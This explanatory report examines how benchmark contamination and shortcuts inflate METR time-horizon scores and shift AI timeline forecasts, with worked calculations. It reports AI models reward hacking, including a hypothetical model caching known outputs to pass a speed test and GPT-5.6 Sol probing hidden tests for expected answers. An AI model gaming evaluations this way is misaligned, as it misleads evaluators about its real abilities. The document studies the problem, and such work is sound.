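# How sensitive AI timeline forecasts are to inflated benchmark scores

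## How a benchmark result becomes a forecast date

An AI timeline forecast estimates when AI systems will reach a specified level of ability, such as writing software as well as a company's engineers or doing AI research without human help. Some forecasters survey experts or use the odds on prediction markets. Others extend a measured trend until it crosses a threshold chosen in advance. Trend forecasts rely almost entirely on benchmarks for their measurements, so an error in the scores shifts the forecast date.

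### Benchmarks, contamination and shortcuts

A benchmark tests AI capabilities with a set of tasks and a rule for scoring each, and researchers run it on one model after another. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reasonably compares benchmarks to "batteries of standardized exams". Like exam problems, benchmark tasks matter because they stand in for thousands of others that could have been set. But performance on the tested tasks can be a very poor guide to performance on the untested ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that by 2018 language models beat humans on a reading comprehension benchmark and were still useless for most tasks.

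Contamination means that benchmark tasks, answers or close copies of them appear in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, can easily be contaminated because its tasks ask the model to repair faults that the maintainers of large open-source projects, such as the web framework Django, have already repaired in public. A model trained on those repairs may reproduce them from memory, which raises its score without making it better at repairing faults that nobody has fixed yet.

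A shortcut is a way to earn the score without doing the task as intended. For example, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, has a task in which the AI must make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. If the scoring script only timed the program on a few known inputs, an AI could pass by storing the right outputs and returning them immediately, without speeding up the program. METR calls it cheating or reward hacking when a model exploits the test or breaks its rules.

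Evaluators can often catch a shortcut by reading the record of what the AI did. According to METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag more by hand, and several people then review the flagged runs and re-score them where necessary. Contamination is harder to detect because a remembered solution looks like any other good solution, so prevention works better. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that METR does not share most of its tasks, to lower the chance that anyone trains a model on them.

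About 15% of METR's tasks are public, which allows a rough check for contamination. When METR (2026) left the public tasks out of its calculation, most models' results hardly changed, but the result for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, fell by 40%. Contamination would produce this pattern, but METR traced the drop to high scores on a handful of machine-learning research tasks and thought those scores seemed legitimate. A gap between public and private tasks is therefore grounds for suspicion, but it does not prove contamination.

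A forecaster who suspects inflation can divide the measured result by a factor, called a discount, to allow for contamination and shortcuts. A 2x discount halves the result. If contamination explained all of that 40% drop, the matching discount for Opus 4.6 would be about 1.7x.

Honest scores can also overstate a model's real-world ability, and a discount of this kind does not correct for that. AI companies train their models heavily on tasks that a computer can check automatically, and nearly all benchmark tasks are like this. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) concedes that to avoid overstating real-world performance altogether, it would have to build more realistic training tasks than the companies do, "which is hard". METR's November capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also covers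 tasks that a computer can't check automatically. In one exercise, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### The time horizon

Ordinary benchmark scores are poorly suited to tracking long-term trends. Models soon get nearly everything right, which is called saturation. Harder tests then replace the old ones, but the new scores can't be compared with the old scores. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and staff checked, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

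METR measures every task on one scale, the time it takes a person. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, which is 50% unless the text gives another figure. METR estimates it by timing people on its tasks, running the AI on the same tasks, and fitting a curve of success against task length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes in the data of Kwa and colleagues. One of their 56-minute tasks is to write a short program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from example files. The model had about an even chance of success on tasks of that length. At 80% probability, its horizon was only about 15 minutes.

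The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, some of which a model completes every time and others it never does. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how difficult a task an AI can do, not how long it can work alone, and an AI that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person would. The human times are for someone new to the project, more like a freelancer in their first week than the engineer who wrote the code.

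Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The newest figures are the least certain, because few tasks remain that the best models fail. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Equal multiples of the horizon also may not be equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons with a more flexible curve and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, so a tenfold jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

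The forecasts also use two other measurements. METR's RE-Bench compares an AI's results on open-ended machine-learning research engineering tasks with those of human experts who had about eight hours for each. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for a model's general ability.

### Results that are too low

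Faults in a benchmark can also make scores too low, for example when a scoring script rejects a correct answer. Such faults matter most at high levels of reliability. METR notes that if 2% of a benchmark's tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% time horizon would come out as zero.

Weak prompting has a similar effect. To take on long tasks, an AI needs a scaffold, the software that gives it instructions and tools and manages its memory, and a poor scaffold hides what the AI can do. Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks getting good performance from each of two models and used the same scaffold, with at most minor changes, for the others. For that reason, they call their results "a reasonable lower bound". They also spent little on computing. More than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged, so a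 larger budget might have produced better results.

Errors in the human completion times can also make a model's horizon look shorter. METR estimates a task's length from the people who finished it and ignores those who gave up, so it probably underestimates the length of some hard tasks. When the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) counted the failed attempts in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, models' horizons rose by 28 to 47%. A correction of that size would cancel a 1.3x to 1.5x discount for cheating, so applying only the discount could make the horizon too low.

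### From a score to a date

Most forecasts of this kind have three parts, and some add another. The starting value is the latest measured result. The growth rate is the speed at which results have been rising, usually written as a doubling time, the time that a growing quantity takes to double. The threshold is the value of the measured quantity at which the forecaster says the milestone has arrived. The optional part is a feedback term, by which AI speeds up its own development. Without feedback, the arithmetic fits on one line:

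date = date of the starting value + doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ starting value)

The logarithm is the number of doublings that remain. For example, Kwa and colleagues start from o1, which has a horizon of 39 minutes, and use a past doubling time of 218 days. Their threshold is one month of human work, which is 167 working hours, or 10,020 minutes. That is about 257 times o1's horizon, or 8 doublings, which take 4.8 years at 218 days each. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, so the forecast date is about September 2029.

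The forecast date comes sooner if AI speeds up AI research. Kwa and colleagues expect AI to take over a substantial part of that research once horizons reach tens of hours. If this happens at 20 hours and progress then runs twice as fast, the doubling time falls to 109 days. The first 4.9 doublings still take 1,078 days, but the last 3.1 take 334 days instead of 668, so the date moves eleven months earlier, to October 2028. A fuller model would also let the speed-up grow. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a feedback loop in which each model that does part of the research brings the next one sooner, and the next one does a larger part.

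The starting value is read directly from a benchmark, and the growth rate comes from a line through many such readings. The threshold depends more on judgement. Kwa and colleagues chose one month partly because new employees begin to be useful after about that long. According to the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, one expert consulted for the group's forecast *AI 2027* thought that an AI would need a horizon of about six weeks to equal human coders, with an 80% interval from 16 hours to 4,000 hours, a range of 8 doublings. Forecasters who distrust benchmarks can also set a higher threshold, but if they then lower the starting value for the same reason, they count the problem twice.

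Estimates of feedback, meaning how much AI speeds up its own development, can also come from benchmarks. After eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated in November 2026 that benchmark scores there had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The estimate is based on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, so if scores on the underlying tests had become more inflated over that year, some of the apparent feedback would be inflation.

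The worked date already looks too late, whereas sceptics worry that such dates are too early. With a 218-day doubling time, horizons should have reached about 2.5 hours by February 2026, but METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 that month. Even the bottom of METR's interval, 5 hours, is twice the trend value. If only the Opus 4.6 estimate were discounted, it would have to be divided by nearly 5 to match the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a much shorter forecast that also proved too low. In January, Cotra started from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, assumed growth a little faster than the long-run trend, and guessed 24 hours for the end of the year. The 12-hour estimate arrived within weeks, and she now thinks her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative, though she does not take the 12 hours literally.

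### Three families of forecast

Task-horizon forecasts extend METR's trend, as in the example above, and take both the starting value and the growth rate from benchmark results. They are popular partly because there is a lack of alternatives. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", though Witkin thinks it shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

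Compute-based forecasts project how much computing power companies will use to train AI systems, often together with gains from better algorithms. Some use benchmarks to convert an amount of computing into a level of ability, sometimes through more than one measure. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that, among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five ECI points went with a doubling of the 80% time horizon. A forecaster can use that relationship to convert a projected ECI score into a task length for a model METR has never measured.

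Scenario forecasts describe how AI development might unfold, with dates, and they use benchmarks to date the key event in the story. In AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, that event is the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply.

These families overlap a good deal. Naam observes that the well-known charts of a coming AI take-off often rest on the same concept and data as METR's. When a task-horizon forecast and a scenario agree on a year, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same inflated horizons would have moved both dates in the same direction.

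## What a discount does to an extrapolated date

When a forecaster extends the time horizon at a constant doubling time, the effect of a discount takes one line to work out. Let H0 be the horizon today, H* the threshold and d the doubling time. The wait until the milestone is then

wait = d × log₂(H* ÷ H0)

The example throughout this section uses a starting horizon of 16 hours, a threshold of 2,000 hours (about one work-year) and a doubling time of 4 months. These are round numbers close to the data. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether organisations will use AI to build software they now buy, fitted a line to METR's results since 2023 and found a doubling time of about 129 days, or 4.2 months. The longest horizon in its data is 17.4 hours, slightly above the 16 hours at which METR's measurements stop being reliable. A 2,000-hour horizon is not an agreed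 milestone, so the results below are illustrations, not forecasts.

The threshold is 125 times the starting value, so the horizon must double 6.97 times to reach it. At 4 months per doubling, that takes 27.9 months.

### Discounting the starting horizon

A discount of k replaces H0 with H0 ÷ k. The logarithm turns that division into a separate term:

wait = d × log₂(H* ÷ H0) + d × log₂(k)

The second term is the delay. A 2x discount adds one doubling, or 4 months, so the wait becomes 31.9 months. A 4x discount adds two doublings, or 8 months, so the wait becomes 35.9 months.

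The delay a discount adds does not depend on the threshold. If the forecaster required a horizon of only one work-month (167 hours), the wait would be 13.5 months, and a 4x discount would still add 8 months. Inflation therefore matters proportionally more for milestones that seem close.

An error in the starting value shifts the arrival date less when the doubling time is shorter, because the trend makes up the difference sooner. When Kwa and colleagues published their trend, they noted that measurements wrong by a factor of 10 would change arrival dates by only about two years, which is 3.3 doublings at 7 months each. With a doubling time of 4 months, the same error would shift the dates by about 13 months.

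The calculations above assume that all doublings are equivalent. Nguyen and Fithian found that this assumption fails for tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes, and they see no reason in advance why tasks longer than today's should follow the pattern of existing ones. METR's tasks run to about 30 hours, so six of the seven doublings in the example involve longer tasks than METR has tested. The doublings that a 4x discount adds, from 4 hours to 16, are within the tested range. The 8-month delay is therefore better supported than the 27.9-month wait.

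### Raising the threshold instead

With a constant doubling time, the wait depends only on the ratio of the threshold to the starting value, so multiplying the threshold by k has the same effect as dividing the starting value by k. Either cutting the start from 16 hours to 4 or raising the threshold from 2,000 hours to 8,000 makes the threshold 500 times the start and the wait 35.9 months. A forecaster who made both changes for the same reason would add 16 months instead of 8.

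*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the supplement that explains how AI 2027 dates its superhuman coder, includes an example of a raised threshold. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real work, but he required ten years on METR's tasks, mainly because they leave out some of the difficulties of real work. With the 4-month doubling time used here, this 20x increase would add about 17 months, and so would a 20x discount on the starting horizon.

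### When doublings get shorter

Growth is superexponential when each doubling takes less time than the one before. Lifland and Jurkovic model it by making each doubling 10% shorter than the last. They argue that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks, though they are unsure whether this holds for AI. The AI Futures Project takes the argument further and expects an AI to need more new skills to get from one-second to one-day tasks than from one-year to hundred-thousand-year tasks, because long projects are mostly sequences of shorter ones that the AI has to plan and keep track of.

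If the first doubling takes d, the second takes 0.9d, the third 0.81d, and so on. The sum of n doublings is

wait = d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

In the example, 10d is 40 months and n is 6.97, so 0.9ⁿ is 0.48. The wait is 40 × 0.52, or 20.8 months, about seven months less than with a constant doubling time.

A discount now adds log₂(k) doublings to n, and the delay is

delay = 10d × 0.9ⁿ × (1 − 0.9^log₂(k))

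A 2x discount adds 1.9 months (40 × 0.48 × 0.1), and a 4x discount adds 3.6 months (40 × 0.48 × 0.19). These delays are less than half as long as before because the extra doublings come at the end of the sequence, after the doubling time has shrunk from its initial 4 months.

Under this formula, the remaining doublings can never take more than 10d in total, which is 40 months here, however many there are. If today's best model had a horizon of one second instead of 16 hours, the forecast would still reach 2,000 hours in about 36 months. A forecast like this barely responds to its starting value, so it will look robust to inflated benchmarks even if the benchmarks are almost worthless.

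The formula's weakness is that it starts shortening the doublings today, whatever today's horizon is. In an update to the forecast, Lifland said that anyone who greatly lowers the starting horizon should also lower the probability of superexponential growth from that point, because the arguments for it are stronger at long horizons. Suppose that doublings only begin to shorten once the true horizon reaches 16 hours. With a 4x discount, the AI starts at 4 hours and takes 8 months to reach 16 at the ordinary pace. The 20.8-month sequence begins only after that, so the discount delays the forecast date by the full 8 months.

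Lifland and Jurkovic also gave a smaller probability to growth that slows, with each doubling taking 10% longer than the last. The wait is then 10d × (1.1ⁿ − 1), or 37.7 months in the example. The extra doublings are now the longest, so a 2x discount adds 7.8 months and a 4x discount adds 16.3.

### Feedback from AI research

Feedback also shortens later doublings, but the speedup comes from the AI's capabilities. Suppose, as in the earlier example based on Kwa and colleagues' trend, that progress runs twice as fast once the horizon reaches 20 hours. An AI that starts at 16 hours reaches 20 hours in 1.3 months. The remaining 6.6 doublings take 2 months each, for a total of 14.6 months.

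A 2x discount still adds 4 months, even though most doublings now take 2 months, because the doubling it adds, from 8 hours to 16, comes before the speed-up. A 4x discount still adds 8 months. That is now 55% of the original wait, compared with 29% without feedback, because feedback shortens the original wait but not the delay the discount adds.

Feedback makes the delay longer in two cases. The first is when it operates alongside superexponential growth that starts today. The same speed-up at 20 hours would cut the superexponential wait from 20.8 months to 11.1, but a 4x discount would then add 5.5 months instead of 3.6, because the discount also postpones the speed-up. The second is when the estimate of the feedback is itself inflated. If doublings are constant and a forecaster applies a 4x discount but also concludes that AI will make progress 1.5 times as fast rather than twice as fast,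 the wait becomes 27.0 months, so the delay is 12.4 months instead of 8.

With feedback, discounting the start is also no longer equivalent to raising the threshold. Raising the threshold to 8,000 hours adds two doublings at the end, after the speed-up, and together they take 4 months. A 4x discount on the start adds two doublings at the beginning, and together they take 8 months. A forecaster who expects feedback therefore has to decide what the inflated scores mean. If current models are weaker than they look, the speed-up in AI research will also start later. If they are as capable as measured but the final job is harder than the tasks suggest, the speed-up will arrive on time.

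### When inflation reaches the growth rate

So far, the discount has changed the starting value but not the doubling time. That is correct if benchmarks have always overstated AI's abilities by the same factor. If every past horizon was 4x too long, correcting them lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues' remark about an error of 10x also depends on the factor being constant.

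The slope changes if inflation has grown. With a doubling time of 4 months, the horizon went through six doublings over the past 24 months, from 15 minutes to 16 hours. Suppose that the 15 minutes was accurate but the 16 hours is 4x too high. The true horizon is then 4 hours, and 2 of the 6 doublings were inflation:

d = 24 ÷ (6 − 2) = 6 months, so wait = 6 × log₂(2,000 ÷ 4) = 53.8 months

The wait has nearly doubled. Of the extra 26 months, the lower starting value accounts for 8 and the slower growth for 18. More generally, if inflation of k built up over a period of W months, the corrected doubling time is

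d′ = W ÷ (W ÷ d − log₂(k))

The effect of the discount depends heavily on the length of the period. If the same 4x had built up over 48 months, it would account for two doublings out of twelve. The corrected doubling time would be 4.8 months and the wait about 43 months. Forecasters often prefer a short, recent period because it reflects current training methods, but a shorter period also contains fewer real doublings, so the same inflation distorts the trend more. The calculation compares only the two ends of the period. If all the inflation were in the newest model, it would change the slope of a line fitted through many models by less than this.

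A forecaster could predict benchmark results correctly and still get the milestone's date wrong. Suppose inflation keeps growing by 4x every 24 months. The measured horizon would then reach 2,000 hours after 27.9 months, as the uncorrected trend implies. By then, inflation would have grown to 20x, and the true horizon would be about 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks.

Even without inflation, the growth rate is the more sensitive input, because any error in it is repeated in every remaining doubling. In the example, each month added to the doubling time adds about 7 months to the wait. Malo and colleagues give a 95% interval of 102 to 154 days for the doubling time since 2023, and that range alone would put the wait anywhere from 23 to 35 months. They estimate the uncertainty in their dates by repeatedly redrawing the set of models behind the trend. This shows how much the dates depend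 on particular models, but it can't detect inflation that rises steadily across all of them, because every redrawn set would contain the same bias.

Genuine gains can also mislead if they can't be repeated. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 update, put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months and attributed much of the speed to companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The post's best guess was that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a large share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so quickly. If the doubling time in the example went from 4 months back to the older 7, the wait would be 48.8 months, even with no discount on the starting value. A slowdown alone would therefore not show whether the earlier scores were inflated.

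### The results together

The table shows how many months it takes to get from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, with the delay that each discount causes in brackets. Every row starts with a 4-month doubling time, and the delays are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Assumption about growth | No discount | 2x discount | 4x discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | 27.9 | 31.9 (+4.0) | 35.9 (+8.0) |
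| Each doubling 10% shorter, starting today | 20.8 | 22.7 (+1.9) | 24.4 (+3.6) |
| Each doubling 10% shorter, starting at a true horizon of 16 hours | 20.8 | 24.8 (+4.0) | 28.8 (+8.0) |
| Each doubling 10% longer | 37.7 | 45.5 (+7.8) | 54.0 (+16.3) |
| Constant doubling time, with progress twice as fast from 20 hours | 14.6 | 18.6 (+4.0) | 22.6 (+8.0) |
| Each doubling 10% shorter, starting today, with progress twice as fast from 20 hours | 11.1 | 14.0 (+2.9) | 16.6 (+5.5) |
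| Constant doubling time, with all the inflation arising in the past 24 months | 27.9 | 38.2 (+10.4) | 53.8 (+25.9) |

A 4x discount delays the milestone by 3.6 to 25.9 months, depending on the row. Inflation of 2x that arose in the past two years delays it by 10.4 months, compared with 8 months for 4x inflation that was there all along. To correct a date, a forecaster needs to know how inflated both the older and the newest scores were.

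## How cheating, scoring rules and scarce long tasks move METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon already accounts for some kinds of inflation, so a forecaster who discounts it without knowing how METR calculates it can easily correct for the same problem twice. The calculation also has weaknesses unrelated to contamination or shortcuts, and some of them change the horizon as much as a 2x discount does.

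### From task results to a horizon

METR's current suite has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. Each task has a human time, the time a person needs to complete it. If people have been timed completing the task, the human time is the geometric mean of their successful attempts, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR has no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate.

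An AI then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results that falls as tasks get longer:

success probability = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

The task's human time is t, and the horizon is h. When t equals h, the formula gives 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. The slope β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best explain the passes and failures, and it gives each task from a large family less weight so that similar tasks don't dominate the result. It fits each model separately and uses release dates only to draw the trend line.

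For Claude Opus 4.6, h is 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, which makes β about 0.6. On this shallow curve, the model has an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 37% chance on a 30-hour task. A small change in the success rate therefore moves the 50% horizon a long way. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded five percentage points less often at every length, its 50% horizon would be 8.6 hours instead of 12.

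### Three horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In some runs, the model tried to find out what the hidden tests contained or what answer they expected, instead of doing the task. METR calculated the horizon three times, scoring those runs differently each time. The last column of the table applies the example from the previous section, with a threshold of 2,000 hours and a doubling time of 4 months.

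| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Months to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 29.9 |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 19.3 |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given | under 11.6 |

A single decision about scoring makes the highest horizon at least 24 times the lowest. That gap is 4.6 doublings, or about 18 months if the horizon doubles every 4 months. At the same rate, a 4x discount moves the forecast date by 8 months.

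METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. The two higher values are far above the 16 hours at which its suite stops being reliable. Excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval for that estimate extends to 11,400 hours, or nearly six work-years. Even the standard figure's interval covers three doublings.

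METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to judge one model, but it means Sol can't serve as independent evidence for the trend. A confidentiality agreement also gave OpenAI approval over the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

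Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model did the work. It is less suitable for estimating what the model could have done, because a model may cheat on a task it could have solved honestly. Sol's horizon for honest work could therefore be longer than 11.3 hours. Leaving out the cheating runs makes the horizon too long if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, because the remaining runs are the easier ones for it. Counting cheating as success is useful only as an upper limit.

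The standard figure of 11.3 hours already counts detected cheating as failure, so a forecaster who halves it "because the model cheats" corrects for the same cheating twice. A further discount can only account for contamination and for cheating that the reviewers missed.

The fitted curve shows how much of either a given discount implies. A forecaster who applies a 4x discount to Opus 4.6 believes that its true horizon is 3 hours. METR's curve gives the model a success rate of about 70% on three-hour tasks, so about 28% of its successes at that length must be false for the true rate to be 50%. A 2x discount would require 17% of the successes on six-hour tasks to be false. These figures are rough, because METR would refit the whole curve after removing the false successes, but someone could test them by re-reading a sample of successful runs.

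Cheating can also distort the growth rate. If newer models cheat more often, METR's scoring will lower their horizons more than those of older models, and the trend will look too slow. If METR fails to detect the extra cheating, the trend will look too fast. METR says the amount of cheating it observes can depend on the prompts in its scaffold and the wording of each task, so part of any difference between models may come from the set-up. Sol did not affect the trend most forecasters use. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's chart ended in May 2026 with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model.

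### Too few long tasks

Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and none takes longer than 30 hours. The long tasks matter most for the newest models because these models pass nearly everything else. In its January note on the limits of its method, METR says that about 170 tasks were enough for the original paper but that the lack of tasks longer than two hours was becoming a problem.

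Running each task several times adds little information. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, an AI either passed a task on every attempt or failed it on every attempt. If the attempts were independent, as METR's method assumes, this would happen about 60% of the time. The 31 long tasks therefore provide little more than 31 observations per model. For the same reason, a shortcut or a remembered solution may well turn a task from a consistent failure into a consistent pass.

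Opus 4.6's results on METR's public tasks show that a few tasks can greatly change a model's time horizon. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, had failed some attempts on four of the five RE-Bench tasks in the suite, with success rates of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. Opus 4.6 raised these to 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Without the public tasks, its horizon falls by 40% to 7 hours 11 minutes, and those gains account for nearly all of the drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks by METR found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. Even if the scores are real, the horizon would be much shorter if METR had happened to pick different tasks.

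With so few long tasks, failures on the very short ones also affect the estimated horizon. The logistic curve predicts that a capable model will almost never fail an easy task, but real models sometimes do. The fit can only account for those failures by making the curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better.

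Other reasonable curves reduce the horizons of recent models by up to 35%. One of them, which gives every model the same slope, predicted results on unseen task families better than the others METR tried, and it puts Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours 20 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian compared the shared-slope curve with METR's standard curve on twelve measures of predictive accuracy, and the shared-slope curve did better on eleven.

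In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting software. A penalty on steep slopes had made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty shortened the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. The penalty had tended to make the horizons of weak models too short, so growth had looked a little faster than it was.

### How long the tasks really take

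The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about 3x of a task's true length and that 80% of expert estimates fall within 4x. Errors of this size tend to inflate the longest horizons, because the tasks that appear longest are partly those whose times were overestimated by chance. A model that passes them gets credit for longer tasks than it completed.

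To estimate the effect, METR added noise to the task times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is very uncertain, and METR can't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60% for the best models. A simpler test that capped all task lengths at 8 hours reduced recent horizons by 10 to 15%. The noise had made little difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, so correcting for it would also slow the trend slightly.

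If METR used only its private tasks and also corrected for noise, Opus 4.6's horizon would be 5 hours 20 minutes. This reduction of about 2.2x equals nearly 5 months of progress at a 4-month doubling time, and it doesn't assume that the model cheated. A forecaster who starts from this figure should be careful about adding a discount for contamination, because excluding the public tasks already removes the results most open to suspicion of contamination.

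Some possible corrections would instead lengthen the horizons. One is to include the people who gave up, as described earlier. Another is to take an ordinary average of the times of successful attempts, which would increase the horizons by about 25%, according to METR's January note. But timing the best engineers at AI companies would shorten the horizons, because they would finish faster than the contractors METR timed.

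Witkin objects that METR's results rest on a very small and biased sample of people, drawn from its own circle. METR describes them as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most from universities in the world's top 100. The resulting error is hard to estimate, but ErnestScribbler calculated that if the sample were faster or slower than typical people by as much as one person usually differs from another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or nearly 5 months if each doubling takes 4 months.

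The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, because an error that affects all the human times equally does not change the growth rate. A 10% error in a 4-month doubling time adds up to 2.8 months over seven doublings.

That reassurance depends on the errors being similar for short and long tasks, and there are two reasons to doubt that. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, has pointed out that most of the long tasks have no timings. If the experts' estimates of their lengths were consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

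### New tasks changed the growth rate

In January 2026, METR replaced its original suite, Time Horizon 1.0, with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The removed and revised tasks generally had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or weaknesses that made them easy to cheat on. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which made the estimates for strong models more precise. For example, the upper end of Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. But METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 long tasks, compared with 6 of the 14 in the old suite, so the extra precision came mostly from tasks with estimated lengths.

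METR also switched to different software for running the tests, but most of the change in the horizons came from the tasks and from chance. Under the new suite, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of GPT-4's November 2023 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. GPT-5's horizon therefore went from about 16 times that of the GPT-4 version to about 59 times. The two models came out 21 months apart, so the implied doubling time between them fell from 5.2 months to 3.6, although neither model had changed.

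Replacing the tasks cut the doubling time across all models since 2023 from 165 days to 131, a larger change than any of ErnestScribbler's variations in the human times produced. METR considers the new suite an improvement overall, but thinks its tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend.

### Are all doublings alike?

In an October 2026 re-analysis of 26 AIs, Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty for AI directly from which models passed it, then compared that difficulty with the time humans take to do the task. Difficulty rises with human time over most of the range, but not between 2 and 30 minutes. Their horizons differ most from METR's for models that scored between 2 and 15 minutes.

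This matters for the growth rate because the trend since 2023 starts inside that range. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is 6.5 doublings. The first 3.1 of those doublings were below 30 minutes. If these early ones were unusually easy, a forecaster who extends the whole trend will predict later doublings too early.

The recent figures give only limited support to that worry. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes on the new suite, and Opus 4.5 followed nine months later. Both are above the flat stretch, and the horizon doubled every 3.7 months between them. Two models are weak evidence for a growth rate, especially as Opus 4.5's interval runs from 170 to 729 minutes, but the pace of growth in 2025 does not seem to depend on the easy range.

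Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted each AI's estimated ability without converting it into human time, the rescaled result was almost identical to METR's chart. That suggests the chart tracks a real rise in performance on these tasks, even where the conversion into hours is poor. The match can't show whether the performance was honest, because a false success raises both the ability estimate and the horizon.

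### Which doubling time to use

METR's January update gave three doubling times for different periods. For each one, the table shows how long seven doublings would take, enough to raise the horizon from 16 hours to roughly 2,000. It also shows how much time dividing the starting horizon by four would add.

| Models included | Doubling time | Seven doublings | Added by a 4x discount |
|---|---|---|---|
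| Since 2024 | 89 days | 20 months | 6 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 30 months | 9 months |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 45 months | 13 months |

The choice of period moves the date by 25 months. That is about twice the largest delay in the last column, and about twice the 12 months covered by METR's 95% interval for the trend since 2023 (107 to 161 days).

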